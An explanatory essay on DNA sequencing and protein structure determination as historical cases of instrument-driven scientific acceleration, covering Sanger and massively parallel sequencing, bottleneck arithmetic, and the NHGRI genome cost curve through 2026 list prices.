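# DNA sequencing and automated structural biology as precedents for instrument-driven scientific acceleration

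## What an instrument can speed up, and how the speed-up is measured

DNA sequencing finds the order of the chemical letters in a piece of DNA, and protein structure determination finds where a protein's atoms sit in space. For decades, both were slow and done largely by hand. Between 2001 and 2026, the cost of reading a human genome fell far faster than the cost of computing, and automated X-ray and electron-microscope methods made it nearly routine to determine many protein structures that would once have taken several years. Instrument-driven acceleration is a rise in a field's output that comes mainly from a new or much cheaper measuring machine, and these two fields are among its clearest modern cases. The size of the acceleration depends on which output is counted.

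### Reading DNA

DNA is a long chain of four chemical units, or bases, abbreviated A, C, G and T, whose order carries hereditary information. A genome is all of an organism's DNA. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion bases, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which has tracked sequencing costs at the centres it funds. Laboratories break the DNA into pieces, determine the order of the bases in each piece, and use a computer to put the pieces back in order. Each continuous sequence obtained from a piece is called a read. Reads contain errors and are spread unevenly across the genome, so every position has to appear in several of them. Coverage is the average number of reads that include each position.

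In 1977 Frederick Sanger published the method that came to dominate the field, and *The sequence of sequencers* (Heather and Chain, 2016) describes its steps. An enzyme copies the unknown DNA in four separate tubes. Each tube holds a small amount of a defective version of one base, and a copy stops growing whenever the enzyme adds a defective base. The tube with defective A fills with copies that end at each position where an A belongs, and likewise for the other letters. An electric current then pulls the copies through a gel, which sorts them by length in four parallel lanes, one for each tube. The copies' radioactive labels leave bands on X-ray film, and noting the lane of each band, from the shortest copy to the longest, gives the sequence.

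Sequencing DNA by hand was slow. Richard Wilson, a graduate student in the early 1980s, recalled in *DNA Sequencing* (Offord, 2016) that his group would start the gels, go to dinner, return at about two in the morning to lay film on them, develop the film the next day and then read out the letters by eye. A skilled technician could manage perhaps 30,000 bases a year, according to *Caltech Scientists Develop Super-Fast DNA Analyzer* (Los Angeles Times, 1986). At that rate, one person would need 100,000 years to read 3 billion bases once. *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (National Academy of Sciences, 1988) estimated that each segment needed to be read about three times with careful preparation and about ten times without it. By then the public database held about 15 million bases, of which a little over 2 million were human, or 0.07 per cent of the genome.

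### Finding the structure of a protein

Proteins are also chains, made of amino acids, and a protein's function depends on the shape its chain folds into. Researchers grade a structure by its resolution, the finest detail it shows, measured in ångströms (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre). A smaller number means finer detail.

Crystallography is the older of the main methods. A single molecule scatters X-rays too weakly to measure, so the experimenter first has to grow a crystal containing billions of copies, whose signals add up. Proteins do not naturally line up like this, and according to *Protein Crystallography in Vaccine Research and Development*, crystallization is often the step that limits the pace of the whole process. A beam sent through the crystal then produces a pattern of spots. The film records how bright each spot is but not the phase, the point in its cycle at which each scattered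 wave arrives. Without the phases, nobody can calculate the molecule's shape from the spots. *Wandering about allostery* describes how, around 1953, Max Perutz and his collaborators in Cambridge found a way round this "phase problem" by reacting haemoglobin, the oxygen carrier of blood, with mercury. The heavy atoms changed the brightness of the spots, and the group could work out the phases from the differences.

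Early protein crystallography projects lasted for much of a career. Blundell, who joined Dorothy Hodgkin's insulin group at Oxford in 1967, puts the time from start to structure at 22 years for haemoglobin and 35 for insulin in *Protein crystallography and drug discovery* (2017). Perutz's first haemoglobin structure had a resolution of 5.5 Å, far too coarse to separate atoms. Hodgkin and J. D. Bernal began studying one crystal form of pepsin, a digestive enzyme, in 1932, and its structure was published in 1990.

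These durations are poor evidence about the speed of machines, though people often present them that way. For roughly the first 16 of Perutz's 22 years, no one knew how to recover the phases of a protein crystal, so a faster X-ray camera would only have brought him to that problem sooner. By the 1980s, sequencing had a working method but too few people to carry it out. The National Academy of Sciences committee wrote that finding sequences, as distinct from analysing them, was ideally "an exercise of production, not of research". Instruments can most readily take over that kind of work.

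### Cost, number and discoveries

In June 1986 the Los Angeles Times described a DNA sequencer from Leroy Hood's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology. It would sell for $89,500 and could identify about 1,000 bases an hour, doing nearly a technician's year of work in a day. Hood told reporters that it would help scientists learn as much in the next 15 years as they had in the previous 2,000. The story mixed a price, an output and a forecast about knowledge, as does much of the later writing about scientific instruments.

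It helps to separate three quantities. The cost of one measurement is what a laboratory spends to obtain one result, expressed for example in dollars per million bases, per genome or per protein structure. The number of measurements is how many results a field produces in a year. It depends partly on throughput, the number of measurements a machine or pipeline completes in a given time, and partly on whether anyone has the money, the samples and a reason to keep the machine running. The rate of discoveries or useful products is how often those results lead to something further, such as the gene behind a disease, a diagnostic test or a drug.

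A fall in cost usually raises the number of measurements, but not always, and a government can also raise the number by spending more. More measurements are even less certain to bring more discoveries, as critics of the plan to sequence the human genome argued in the 1980s. The National Academy of Sciences committee conceded that the sequence would expose perhaps as many as 100,000 genes (a considerable overestimate, as it turned out), and that the function of the vast majority would stay unknown for decades. It argued that a complete catalogue would still be worth having, because a biologist studying one signalling protein could immediately identify its relatives. Both sides may have been right, since one was arguing about the number of measurements and the other about the rate of discoveries.

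Cost is by far the easiest of the three to track, which partly explains why it dominates the discussion. It is usually compared with Moore's law, a benchmark from computing. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit was doubling about every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years. At that rate, a given amount of computing becomes about 32 times cheaper in ten years and about 1,000 times cheaper in twenty. NHGRI plots Moore's law on its graphs of sequencing cost because people widely regard a technology that keeps up with it as doing exceedingly well. Sequencing has outpaced it by a wide margin since January 2008.

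Moore's law records what one industry achieved with a great deal of planning. November (2018), in *More than Moore's Mores*, a history of the comparison between Moore's law and sequencing costs, stresses that chip makers drew up a shared roadmap and worked to meet it. He also argues that the comparison let genome researchers show the American public quick progress while medical benefits were slow to arrive. By about 1980, fifteen years after Moore's article, faster chips had reached millions of offices and homes. November found no equivalent for cheap sequencing as of 2018. That contrast may be unfair, since a drug has to pass through years of trials and a spreadsheet does not, but a graph of cost per genome does not show this difference in how long the two kinds of product take.

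### The bottleneck formula

A bottleneck is the step of a process that limits how fast the whole can go. A formula from computer science, which Gene Amdahl's argument of 1967 inspired, shows how much a project gains when one of its steps gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the project's time spent on the step, and s is how many times faster the step becomes. The term 1 − f is the time that stays the same, and f/s is the time the improved step still takes.

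If a project takes 100 days, with 30 spent on measurement and 70 on other work such as preparing samples, analysing data and deciding what to do next, then f is 0.3. An instrument that works ten times faster cuts measurement to 3 days and the project to 73, a speed-up of 1.37. An infinitely fast instrument would still leave 70 days of other work, a speed-up of 1.43. The first tenfold improvement therefore saves 27 of the 30 days that any instrument could save. Measurement then takes up only about 4 per cent of the project, and a second tenfold improvement saves less than three days.

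The result depends heavily on f. If measurement had filled 90 of the 100 days, the same tenfold instrument would have made the project 5.3 times faster, and no instrument could have made it more than ten times faster. This is why the first automatic sequencers so impressed people who had sequenced by hand. Jonathan Eisen, who was a graduate student in the early 1990s, told McCook in *The Automated DNA Sequencer* that 10,000 base pairs would have taken him at least a year by hand. A friend's machine did this task, for which f had been close to 1, in two weeks, and he never sequenced by hand again.

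When a machine speeds up one step, another becomes the bottleneck. The 1986 sequencer sorted and identified DNA fragments automatically, but someone still had to make the fragments by hand. Even with the automatic machines of the late 1980s, people had to check each base by eye, and reading a human genome would have taken 600 years, according to *What was sequencing like before the Human Genome Project?* on the education site yourgenome. In present-day laboratories, preparing samples is often the slow part, according to *Unlocking the efficiency of genomics laboratories with robotic liquid-handling*. A British study of cancer diagnosis found that all-manual processing took as long as six days from request to report, a delay that cheaper sequencing would do very little to shorten.

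### Where the formula stops applying

The speed-up formula compares how long a piece of work took before with how long the same work takes now, but people with a better machine rarely keep doing the same work.

In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) defended a machine with 1,024 processors against sceptics who relied on Amdahl's formula. If 1 per cent of a calculation has to run in sequence, the formula limits the gain from 1,024 processors to 91-fold; at 4 per cent, the limit is 24-fold. His group at Sandia National Laboratories reported a gain of 1,016-fold on a simulation of fluid flow. The gain could be this large because users with a more powerful computer generally enlarge the problem until it fills the machine, and the part that runs in sequence does not grow along with it.

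The same reasoning applies in the laboratory. If the team with the tenfold instrument keeps its 100-day schedule, it can take ten times as many measurements in its 30 days of measuring. The old instrument would have needed 300 days for those measurements and 370 for the whole project, so the gain is 3.7 times, compared with 1.37 for the fixed project. The larger figure is correct only if ten times the data makes no extra work for anyone else. If 20 of the other 70 days go on analysis, and analysis time grows in proportion to the data, the enlarged project takes 280 days with the new instrument and 550 with the old one, a gain of just under two times. Neither figure measures discoveries, since ten times as many measurements may be worth ten times as much as the first batch or hardly more.

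Some projects have no earlier version to compare with. The committee of the National Academy of Sciences expected that, once sequencing was cheap, researchers would compare the same gene across many people and whole regions of DNA across species, and would find uses nobody had yet foreseen. Hardly anyone would have begun such a study when a technician could sequence only 30,000 bases a year, so there is no old duration to put into the formula. For these projects it is more useful to ask what the new measurements let people find out, which can be learned only from the history of each field.

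Writers on the future of science cite DNA sequencing and structural biology as evidence that special-purpose machines can speed up research without general-purpose robots. AI systems may now be able to direct such machines, using the results of each experiment to choose the next. Whether these precedents support the hope that AI-directed machines will speed up research depends on what the instruments changed in each field, which steps stayed slow, and why similar hopes failed elsewhere.

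## How DNA sequencing machines became massively parallel

In the 1990s, automatic DNA sequencers took over parts of Frederick Sanger's 1977 method that people had done by hand, and a few large centres used them to read the first human genome. The machines that went on sale from 2005 made most of the old steps unnecessary. They read millions, and later billions, of DNA fragments at once on a single surface, a technique called massively parallel sequencing.

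### Sanger's method in four colours

Sanger's method uses defective bases to stop the copying of DNA. These bases lack the chemical group to which polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA, would attach the next base. The length of each stopped copy gives a position in the sequence, and its last base gives the letter at that position.

In 1977, identifying the last base of each copy took four tubes, four lanes of gel and a radioactive label. By the 1990s each of the four defective bases carried a dye of its own colour, so one tube and one lane were enough. If the copy starts GATTC, the tube will contain one-base copies that glow in the colour for G, two-base copies that glow in the colour for A, and so on. As the copies move through the gel, shortest first, a laser makes each one glow and a detector records the colours in order. Good reads by this method run from 300 to 900 bases, according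 to *Stepping stones in DNA sequencing* (Stranneheim and Lundeberg, 2012). Beyond that, neighbouring copies differ in length by about one part in a thousand, which is too little for the gel to separate them cleanly.

The first automatic sequencing machines automated little beyond detection. People still had to pour a slab of gel and load the samples into it. By 1987 the machines could produce around 1,000 bases a day, according to *DNA sequencing at 40* (Shendure, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2017), a review by several of the people who developed the technology. Press reports a year earlier had put the rate at 1,000 an hour. The capillary machines of the late 1990s replaced the slab with a set of hair-thin tubes, usually 96, and filled and loaded them automatically.

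Early automated sequencing machines did not reduce the work of preparing the DNA. Sanger's method needs many identical copies of one fragment, and the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read a whole human genome, used bacteria to make them. Its laboratories cut the genome into large pieces, copied each piece in bacteria, broke the copies into small fragments and put those into fresh bacteria. They then picked single colonies, grew each one, purified its DNA and set up a separate sequencing reaction for it. Robots gradually took over much of this work, but the order of the steps stayed the same, and every fragment still needed its own colony and its own tube.

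### Genome centres as factories

Sceptics doubted that such a long chain of steps could ever run cheaply, because every step had to work well. They were right up to a point. If a fragment has to pass through 30 steps and each works 98 per cent of the time, only 55 per cent of fragments get through. If each step works 99.5 per cent of the time, 86 per cent get through. A genome centre therefore had more to gain from routine improvements in reliability than from a faster machine at any one step.

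The centres looked to industry for such improvements. The geneticist Richard Myers, whom Schloss quotes in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond*, recalled that a group of researchers visited Motorola's mobile-phone factory in Illinois. The assembly line had 30 or 40 steps, each with its own quality check, and staff would stop work if a check failed. Myers also described a conflict between improving a pipeline and keeping it running, because changing one step disrupts production. His solution was to keep a development team separate from the production team but close enough to know what the real problems were.

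The centres also bought machines in bulk. In the autumn of 1998, the Sanger Centre in Britain bought 30 capillary machines at $300,000 each, and Eric Lander's centre in Massachusetts bought 125, according to Limn's *The Genomic Open*. By 2001 the largest centres could each produce up to 10 million bases a day. At about 650 bases a read, this required about 15,000 separate reactions a day, or 160 loads of a 96-capillary machine. Few laboratories could work on this scale. NHGRI's budget for sequencing centres peaked at $199.3 million in 2002, and three centres received more than four-fifths of it, based on figures in Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*.

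With so much data coming in, checking it became the slow step. *Base-Calling of Automated Sequencer Traces Using Phred. I. Accuracy Assessment* (1998) warned that output was far short of what a finished human genome by 2005 would require, and that people would have to do less of the data processing. Phred was a program that turned the coloured signal into bases and attached a quality score to each one. The score is

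Q = −10 × log₁₀(P)

where P is the probability that the base is wrong. A score of 20 (written Q20) means one chance in 100 of an error, Q30 one in 1,000 and Q40 one in 10,000. A 650-base read that scores Q20 throughout should contain six or seven errors, and one that scores Q30 will more often than not contain none.

Phred's advantage over earlier base-calling software was that its error estimates were accurate. Green showed in *Base-Calling of Automated Sequencer Traces Using Phred. II. Error Probabilities* that they matched the actual error rates, and the distributor CodonCode's page *Phred* reports the same for data from laboratories that used different enzymes, dyes and gels. When two reads disagreed, a program could therefore trust the one with the higher score, whereas previously a person had looked at both traces.

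Phred quality scores are logarithmic, so the scores of independent reads that agree can be added. If two independent Q20 reads agree, each with a one in 100 chance of error, the chance that both are wrong is about one in 10,000, which was the Human Genome Project's accuracy standard for finished sequence. In practice, errors are not independent, because some stretches of DNA are hard to read every time. The project's draft relied on about 23 billion bases, between seven and eight times the length of the genome, and trained "finishers" still settled the hardest stretches by eye.

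The concentration of sequencing in a few centres raised the question of who could use the results. In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that paid for much of the project, brought about 50 scientists and administrators from five countries to Bermuda. According to *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*, they agreed to put raw data on the internet at once, with no patents and no early access for the centre that had produced it. Some participants feared that their governments or funders would refuse. The meeting's report, quoted in *The Bermuda Triangle*, said that some centres would automatically release every assembled stretch longer than 1,000 bases each day. One stated aim was to keep large centres from gaining a privileged position in exploiting and controlling the human sequence. The agreement let laboratories without sequencing machines use the largest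 centre's output within a day or so.

### Reading fragments on a surface

By 2004 a capillary read of 600 to 700 bases cost about a dollar, and Shendure and colleagues describe further improvements as increasingly marginal. Several groups had been working since the 1980s on methods that did not use a gel. The most successful came from Solexa, which Shankar Balasubramanian and David Klenerman founded in 1998 and the American firm Illumina later bought.

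1. The laboratory breaks the DNA into short fragments, typically a few hundred bases long.
2. An enzyme attaches adapters, short pieces of DNA with a known sequence, to both ends of every fragment. All the fragments now have the same ends, so the same chemicals work on all of them in one tube.
3. The operator washes the fragments over a glass surface that carries a lawn of short strands matching the adapters. Each fragment sticks wherever it lands. A polymerase then copies it on the spot, over and over, until a tight cluster of identical copies surrounds the original.
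4. The machine washes a polymerase and all four bases over the surface. Each base carries a dye in its own colour and a chemical block that prevents another base from following. Every strand therefore takes up exactly one base.
5. A camera photographs the surface. Every cluster shows up as a dot in one of four colours.
6. A chemical removes the dye and the block, and the machine returns to step 4. One round of steps 4 to 6 is a cycle.
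7. When the last cycle is over, a computer lines up the photographs. The colours that one dot showed in successive pictures, in order, are the read for that fragment.

Solexa's method is called sequencing by synthesis. Like Sanger's method, it uses a polymerase and bases that stop the copying. In Sanger's method the stop is permanent, so the machine has to sort the copies by length to read the sequence. Solexa's method uses a reversible stop, which makes all the strands in a cluster pause together after each base while a camera records it. Copying then resumes. Because the strands don't have to be sorted by length, no gel is needed.

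The machine reads clusters of identical strands because a single dye molecule is very faint. Clusters also limit the length of the reads, because in each cycle a few strands fail to take up a base or to lose their block, and they fall out of step with the rest. If 99.5 per cent of strands keep pace in each cycle, 61 per cent are still in step after 100 cycles and only 22 per cent after 300, by which time the dot shows a confusing mix of colours. When Solexa's machine came out in 2006, its good reads were only 30 to 36 bases long. Stranneheim and Lundeberg note that these were shorter than the reads from a method Sanger used in 1975.

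Such short reads would have been nearly useless for assembling the first human genome, but by 2006 there was a finished sequence to compare them with. There are about 4.3 billion possible strings of 16 bases, more than the 3 billion positions in the genome, so a read of 35 bases will usually fit in only one place, except in the genome's many long repeated stretches. The new machines thus depended on the genome that the capillary centres had already assembled, and their early success was in re-reading it.

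### Why output grows so fast

The output of a parallel machine is a simple product:

bases per run = clusters per square millimetre × area imaged × bases per read

If the clusters sit one micrometre apart on a square grid (a round figure for illustration), a square millimetre holds a million of them and a surface of 100 square centimetres holds 10 billion. With reads of 150 bases, the run produces 1.5 trillion bases. Covering that surface to a depth of a tenth of a millimetre takes one millilitre of liquid, so 150 cycles use about 150 millilitres of the mixture of bases, or 15 trillionths of a litre per fragment. A Sanger reaction in a small tube takes a few millionths of a litre, several hundred thousand times as much.

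Spacing the clusters half a micrometre apart lets the same surface hold 40 billion of them, and the run then yields 6 trillion bases from the same 150 millilitres of liquid, with no more work for the operator. This requires a sharper camera and a faster computer, both of which were improving anyway. Enlarging the surface also raises the yield without adding to the operator's work, but it is less efficient because doubling the area doubles the liquid needed. Density is limited by the optics, which cannot separate the colours of clusters that are too close together.

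According to Physics Today's *IPF 2010* (2010), 454 Life Sciences, which had sold the first parallel machine five years earlier, said in 2010 that its sequencers could read 100 million bases in a working day, enough for a human genome in ten days of running round the clock. Ten days would yield 3 billion bases, which covers the genome once. Sequencing the genome of James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, took two months on the same kind of machine. Ultima Genomics (2026) reports that a current machine produces 10 billion reads of up to 300 bases from one silicon wafer.

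| Machine | Bases per run | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Capillary machine, about 2004 | about 62,000 | 96 capillaries × 650 bases |
| 454 machine, 2010 | 100 million | maker's figure for a working day |
| Illumina NovaSeq, 2017 | 1 trillion | two-day run, from Shendure and colleagues |
| Ultima UG200, 2026 | 3 trillion | 10 billion reads × 300 bases, one wafer |

A capillary run took only a few hours, so the gap is smaller per day than per run, but it is still a factor of millions. The last row is an upper limit. Ultima has announced a wafer with 20 billion reads for the second half of 2026. At the 30 wafers a week the company quotes, the same multiplication would imply over 100,000 human genomes a year at 30-fold coverage, but the company claims a little more than 60,000. Either the denser wafers take longer or many of the reads are unusable.

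The change also shows in the output of the Joint Genome Institute, a US government centre. In 2003 it sequenced about 1.5 billion bases a month, equivalent to about 18 billion a year. In 2008 it sequenced 42.8 billion, nearly two and a half times as many. It expected to sequence 1.1 trillion in 2010, a 26-fold rise in two years.

The new machines also removed the need for factory-scale sequencing centres. Shendure and colleagues write that one of the first parallel machines gave a single laboratory the capacity of a Human Genome Project genome centre. NHGRI funded twelve sequencing centres in 2000 and three from 2008 to 2015.

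### Who paid for the new machines

In 2004 NHGRI began a ten-year grant programme to make sequencing 100 times cheaper in five years and another 100 times cheaper five years after that, which meant a genome for about $100,000 and then about $1,000. NHGRI's parent body, the US National Institutes of Health, rarely funded tools. Schloss, who managed the grants, describes an earlier attitude there that laboratories developed technology on the side and that it did not deserve its own grants.

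The money went to projects ranging from low-risk work on making the existing Sanger process smaller and more automatic to high-risk attempts to read DNA by pulling it through a tiny hole. Both companies and universities could apply, and the programme set milestones and held regular meetings of grantees. Of the 67 investigators who won awards between 2004 and 2013, 35 had never held a grant from the National Institutes of Health. Many of these newcomers were physicists and engineers. The programme continued beyond its ten years, and NHGRI's *Extramural Research News Features* (2016) lists a further round of about $6.7 million.

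Schloss writes that the programme contributed funding to versions of virtually all the current commercial parallel methods. The programme began too late to have started the methods that reached the market first. Solexa was already six years old by then. Pyrosequencing, the method 454 used, goes back to an idea that the Swedish biochemist Pål Nyrén had in 1986, and 454 was selling machines by 2005. The programme's influence is clearest at Pacific Biosciences, which grew out of work at Cornell University. The company received a small-business grant, then awards from the 2004 programme, and sold its first machine in 2011.

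Oxford Nanopore, which reads DNA through a hole in a membrane, received no money directly from NHGRI, but it licensed technology from many of the institute's grantees. The first of those grants went to David Deamer and Daniel Branton in 1995, well before the $1,000-genome programme and twenty years before the company's first commercial sequencer in 2015. On this evidence, the $1,000-genome grants probably sped up a field that was already moving. The institute's more distinctive contribution may have been its long support for nanopores before they led to a product.

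### 454, SOLiD and the long-read machines

The 454 machine put each fragment on its own bead, in its own tiny well, and washed one kind of base over the wells at a time. When a strand took up a base, a chain of enzymes, ending with the one that makes fireflies glow, gave off a flash. If the sequence had several identical bases in a row, the strand took them all up at once, and the machine had to estimate how many there were from the brightness of the flash, which became unreliable beyond about five. Its reads were much longer than Solexa's, eventually around 700 bases, but it produced far fewer of them.

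SOLiD, on sale from 2007, used a different enzyme, one that joins DNA strands together, and tested bases in pairs, so each base contributed to two colour signals. This made errors easy to catch. It also meant the output was a string of colours that ordinary software could not use, and few people wrote programs for it. SOLiD produced more data than Illumina's machine until Illumina overtook it. By 2017 nobody was still developing 454 or SOLiD, and Illumina dominated the market.

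Long-read machines survived because they can read stretches of DNA too long for cluster-based machines. Pacific Biosciences' machines record a single polymerase at work in a hole so narrow that light reaches only the bottom, where the enzyme sits. Nanopore machines measure the electric current through a hole in a membrane, which changes with the bases passing through it. Neither method needs a cluster of strands, which can fall out of step, so reads can run to tens of thousands of bases. In 2017, Pacific Biosciences' reads had errors at about one base in ten, but the errors fell at random positions, so enough coverage averaged them out. Its throughput was less than a tenth of that of the best short-read machines. Laboratories turned to long reads for genomes that nobody had assembled before, and for repeated regions of human chromosomes where a short read fits in many places.

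### Automating a procedure and replacing it

Capillary machines greatly increased throughput by automating an existing procedure, while massively parallel machines did so by replacing it. At 650 bases a read, the 23 billion bases behind the draft human genome came from about 35 million reads. Each read needed its own reaction, and people or robots had to pick and grow millions of bacterial colonies to supply those reactions. A capillary machine shortened one step in this process. In the bottleneck formula, it made s large for a modest f, so the centres had to improve the other steps one at a time, with robots and quality checks, to keep them from holding up the machine.

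The parallel machine made picking, growing and purifying unnecessary because it copies each fragment where it lands on the surface. No one handles fragments individually, so sequencing ten times as many requires no extra handling. By 2017, one graduate student with one instrument could produce in two days about 40 times as much sequence as went into the draft human genome.

The remaining handling work now grows with the number of samples. Each person still has to give blood or saliva, and a technician or robot has to extract the DNA, attach the adapters and label it so that software can separate one person's reads from another's. A machine that sequences 60,000 human genomes a year needs more than 1,100 samples a week.

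## The price of a genome from 2001 to 2026

Most graphs of falling sequencing costs use a single dataset from NHGRI. In October 2001 the centres it funded began reporting their spending and output, at first every six months and later every quarter, and the institute used these reports to calculate a cost per genome. That cost fell from about $95.3 million in September 2001 to about $525 in May 2022, where the series ends. This was a fall by a factor of roughly 180,000, or 17.5 halvings, in 20 years and 8 months. If the cost had halved every two years, the rate of Moore's law, it would have halved 10.3 times and a genome would still have cost about $74,000.

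### How NHGRI calculated the cost

For most of these years the centres sequenced few whole human genomes. They worked on the chicken, the chimpanzee, the honeybee and the sea urchin, among others, and human projects became the larger part of their output only in 2009. NHGRI took what they spent per million bases, whatever the species, and scaled it up:

cost per genome = cost per million bases × 3,000 × coverage

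NHGRI calculated the cost of a genome by multiplying the cost per million bases by the length of the human genome, 3,000 million bases, and by the assumed coverage. In September 2001 a million bases cost $5,292 and NHGRI assumed 6-fold coverage, which gives $95.3 million. This is what a genome would have cost if a centre had done all the work at that quarter's rates. Real projects took longer than a quarter and began when rates were higher. The dog genome, published in 2005 and similar in size to ours, cost about $30 million, according to *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, while the calculated cost for October 2005 was $13.8 million.

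NHGRI's calculation covers what it calls production: labour, chemicals, overheads, utilities, machines (with their price spread over three years), the first stage of data processing, and submission to a public database. It leaves out quality control, project management, technology development, computing equipment and all later analysis. That analysis includes fitting the reads together and finding where one person's DNA differs from another's, which is usually the reason for sequencing someone. In the Human Genome Project years, the centres reported "fully loaded" costs that included some technology and software development. NHGRI later narrowed the definition to production alone, so some of the fall in the mid-2000s may come from the change in accounting.

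The cost of the Human Genome Project is a poor baseline for the price of a genome, although people often use it. The US share was about $2.7 billion, but this also paid for mapping, technology development, the genomes of other organisms and research on ethics. NHGRI estimates that the first human sequence itself cost between $500 million and $1 billion, and that a second one of the same kind would have cost about $50 million in 2003. Comparing $3 billion with a present-day price of $100 means comparing a 13-year research programme with, at most, one run on a machine.

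### The change of method in 2008

In January 2008 NHGRI's cost data switched from capillary to massively parallel machines, which required more coverage. NHGRI assumed 6-fold coverage for capillary reads of 500 to 600 bases, 10-fold for the 454 machine, which it used for a single quarter, and 30-fold for the short reads of Illumina and SOLiD. Between October 2007 and April 2008 the cost of a million bases fell from $397 to $15, a factor of 26. The cost per genome fell by a factor of 5.3, because a genome now needed five times as many bases. Over the whole series the cost per base halved almost 20 times and the cost per genome 17.5 times.

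Up to 2007 the cost figure was for a draft genome assembled from its own reads, but from 2008 it was for re-sequencing, which means aligning reads with the finished human genome. Wetterstrand, who ran the cost tracking, and LoTempio write in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that "the $1000 genome is really the $1000 alignment". NHGRI notes that a species without a reference genome would need higher coverage, so the later figures do not apply to newly studied species.

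The change in coverage makes the series understate the fall in the cost of reading DNA, while the change in product makes it overstate the fall in the cost of working out a genome from scratch, so no single correction fixes both errors.

### Halving times

The halving time is a convenient way to compare periods of different length:

halving time = months elapsed / log₂(starting cost / final cost)

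From September 2001 to October 2007, the cost of sequencing a genome fell 13.3-fold. That is 3.7 halvings in 73 months, or one every 19.5 months.

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capillary machines, Sept 2001 to Oct 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 19.5 months |
| Move to parallel machines, Oct 2007 to Oct 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 4.9 months |
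| Slow years, Oct 2011 to April 2015 | $7,743 | $4,211 | 48 months |
| Arrival of the HiSeq X Ten, April to July 2015 | $4,211 | $1,363 | 1.8 months |
| Slow years, July 2015 to May 2022 | $1,363 | $525 | 60 months |
| Moore's law | | | 24 months |

Capillary sequencing was already getting cheaper slightly faster than computing. The cost of sequencing then fell more than 900-fold in four years. Extra spending does not explain this drop, because NHGRI's budget for its centres shrank from $123 million in 2008 to about $111 million in 2009, while their output rose roughly ninefold.

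The decline in the cost of sequencing a genome slowed in late 2011, though accounts often date the slowdown to 2015, when one large drop interrupted it. From October 2011 to May 2022, the cost halved every 33 months on average, which is slower than Moore's law. Sequencing gained its entire lead over computing in the four years after October 2007, and over the other years combined it fell slightly behind.

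The halving times for the slow years are rough because the quarterly figures fluctuate. The cost fell from $5,731 in October 2014 to $3,970 three months later, for example. The last points are the least reliable, because the output totals in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* imply that the centres produced only about 23 human genomes' worth of sequence in each of the last two quarters, compared with about 18,000 in the quarter to November 2019. The totals for the last two quarters are also identical to the nearest million bases, which suggests that somebody divided one total evenly between them.

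From 2016 on, the chapter's cost-per-genome table lists its values three reporting periods too late. Its last row therefore gives $562, while NHGRI's data file gives $525, as does DataHub's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs* for 2022. The chapter's May 2022 cost of $0.006 per million bases works out to about $540 per genome at 30-fold coverage, which is consistent with $525, allowing for rounding.

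### Why the fall slowed

Illumina's machines soon accounted for most of the centres' output, and at the beginning of 2013 NHGRI stopped collecting figures for 454 and SOLiD. By then the centres were in effect buying from one supplier. NHGRI's "cost" includes Illumina's prices for chemicals and machines, so after 2011 the series partly reflects the pricing of a dominant seller with little reason to pass on all of its savings.

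A more innocent explanation is that labour, overheads and sample preparation do not get cheaper along with the sequencing itself, so they make up a growing share of the total. The published series cannot separate the two explanations because NHGRI merged all the cost categories into one in 2009.

The 2015 drop fits the account based on Illumina's position better than the one based on fixed costs. Illumina's HiSeq X Ten arrived that year, and the chapter attributes the saving to running many instruments in parallel, with chemistry that was "largely unchanged". The cost of a genome fell by two-thirds in a single quarter. If labour, overheads and sample preparation stayed roughly the same, they were at most about a third of the cost just before the drop. Most of the $4,211 could therefore be reduced by a new machine sold on new terms. This does not prove the account based on Illumina's position,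 because a larger installation also spreads labour over more genomes.

Patents probably mattered as well, though the evidence is mostly timing. Solexa, whose method Illumina bought, was founded in 1998, and a US patent normally lasts 20 years from filing. Solexa's earliest patents would have begun to expire around 2018 and later ones in the 2020s, about when new companies began selling short-read machines. But 454 and SOLiD had avoided Solexa's patents by using their own chemistry, well before any expired, and they still failed, because a rival also needed a machine that produced cheaper data.

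By 2024 Illumina's rivals were advertising on price. *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* (2024), published that September by one of them, Complete Genomics, describes the fall from the $1,000 genome to the sub-$100 one. Illumina (2026) reports that it still has the largest fleet of high-throughput sequencers, including 890 NovaSeq X machines installed worldwide. In February 2026 it announced that the NovaSeq X's output would rise from 25 billion to 35 billion reads within 18 months. If the price of a run stays the same, the price per read will fall by 29 per cent, equivalent to halving about every three years. The newer companies claim much faster progress.

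### List prices in 2026

In February 2026 Element Biosciences announced VITARI, a benchtop machine that it says will sequence a whole human genome for $100. The machine costs $689,000, and the company planned to start shipping it in the second half of the year. On 20 October Ultima Genomics (2026) announced new chemistry for its UG200 machines that doubles their output, "enabling the $60 genome". PacBio (2026) lists a long-read genome at $345. It also advertises genomes for less than $300, but a footnote limits this price to customers who sequence 5,000 genomes a year and receive discounts.

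Element did not break down its $100. Such offers usually cover little beyond the chemicals for a run, while NHGRI would add a share of the machine's cost. Spread over three years, as in NHGRI's accounts, VITARI costs about $230,000 a year. That adds $46 per genome for a laboratory that sequences 5,000 a year and $460 for one that sequences 500. Labour, sample preparation and overheads are extra. With a list price of $100, the cost of a genome could therefore be well below NHGRI's last figure or well above it, depending on how heavily the machine is used.

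Independent price estimates are scarcer than company announcements. *Sequencing Costs* (2025), a guide for people who train models on biological data, uses $3 per billion bases as a price that most up-to-date machines could achieve in August 2025. A genome at 30-fold coverage needs 90 billion bases, which would cost $270 before sample preparation. Element's $100 genome works out to $1.11 per billion bases, and Ultima's $60 genome to $0.67. The guide's figure is meant for a typical buyer, while the companies' figures are for their best machines at full capacity, so both may be accurate.

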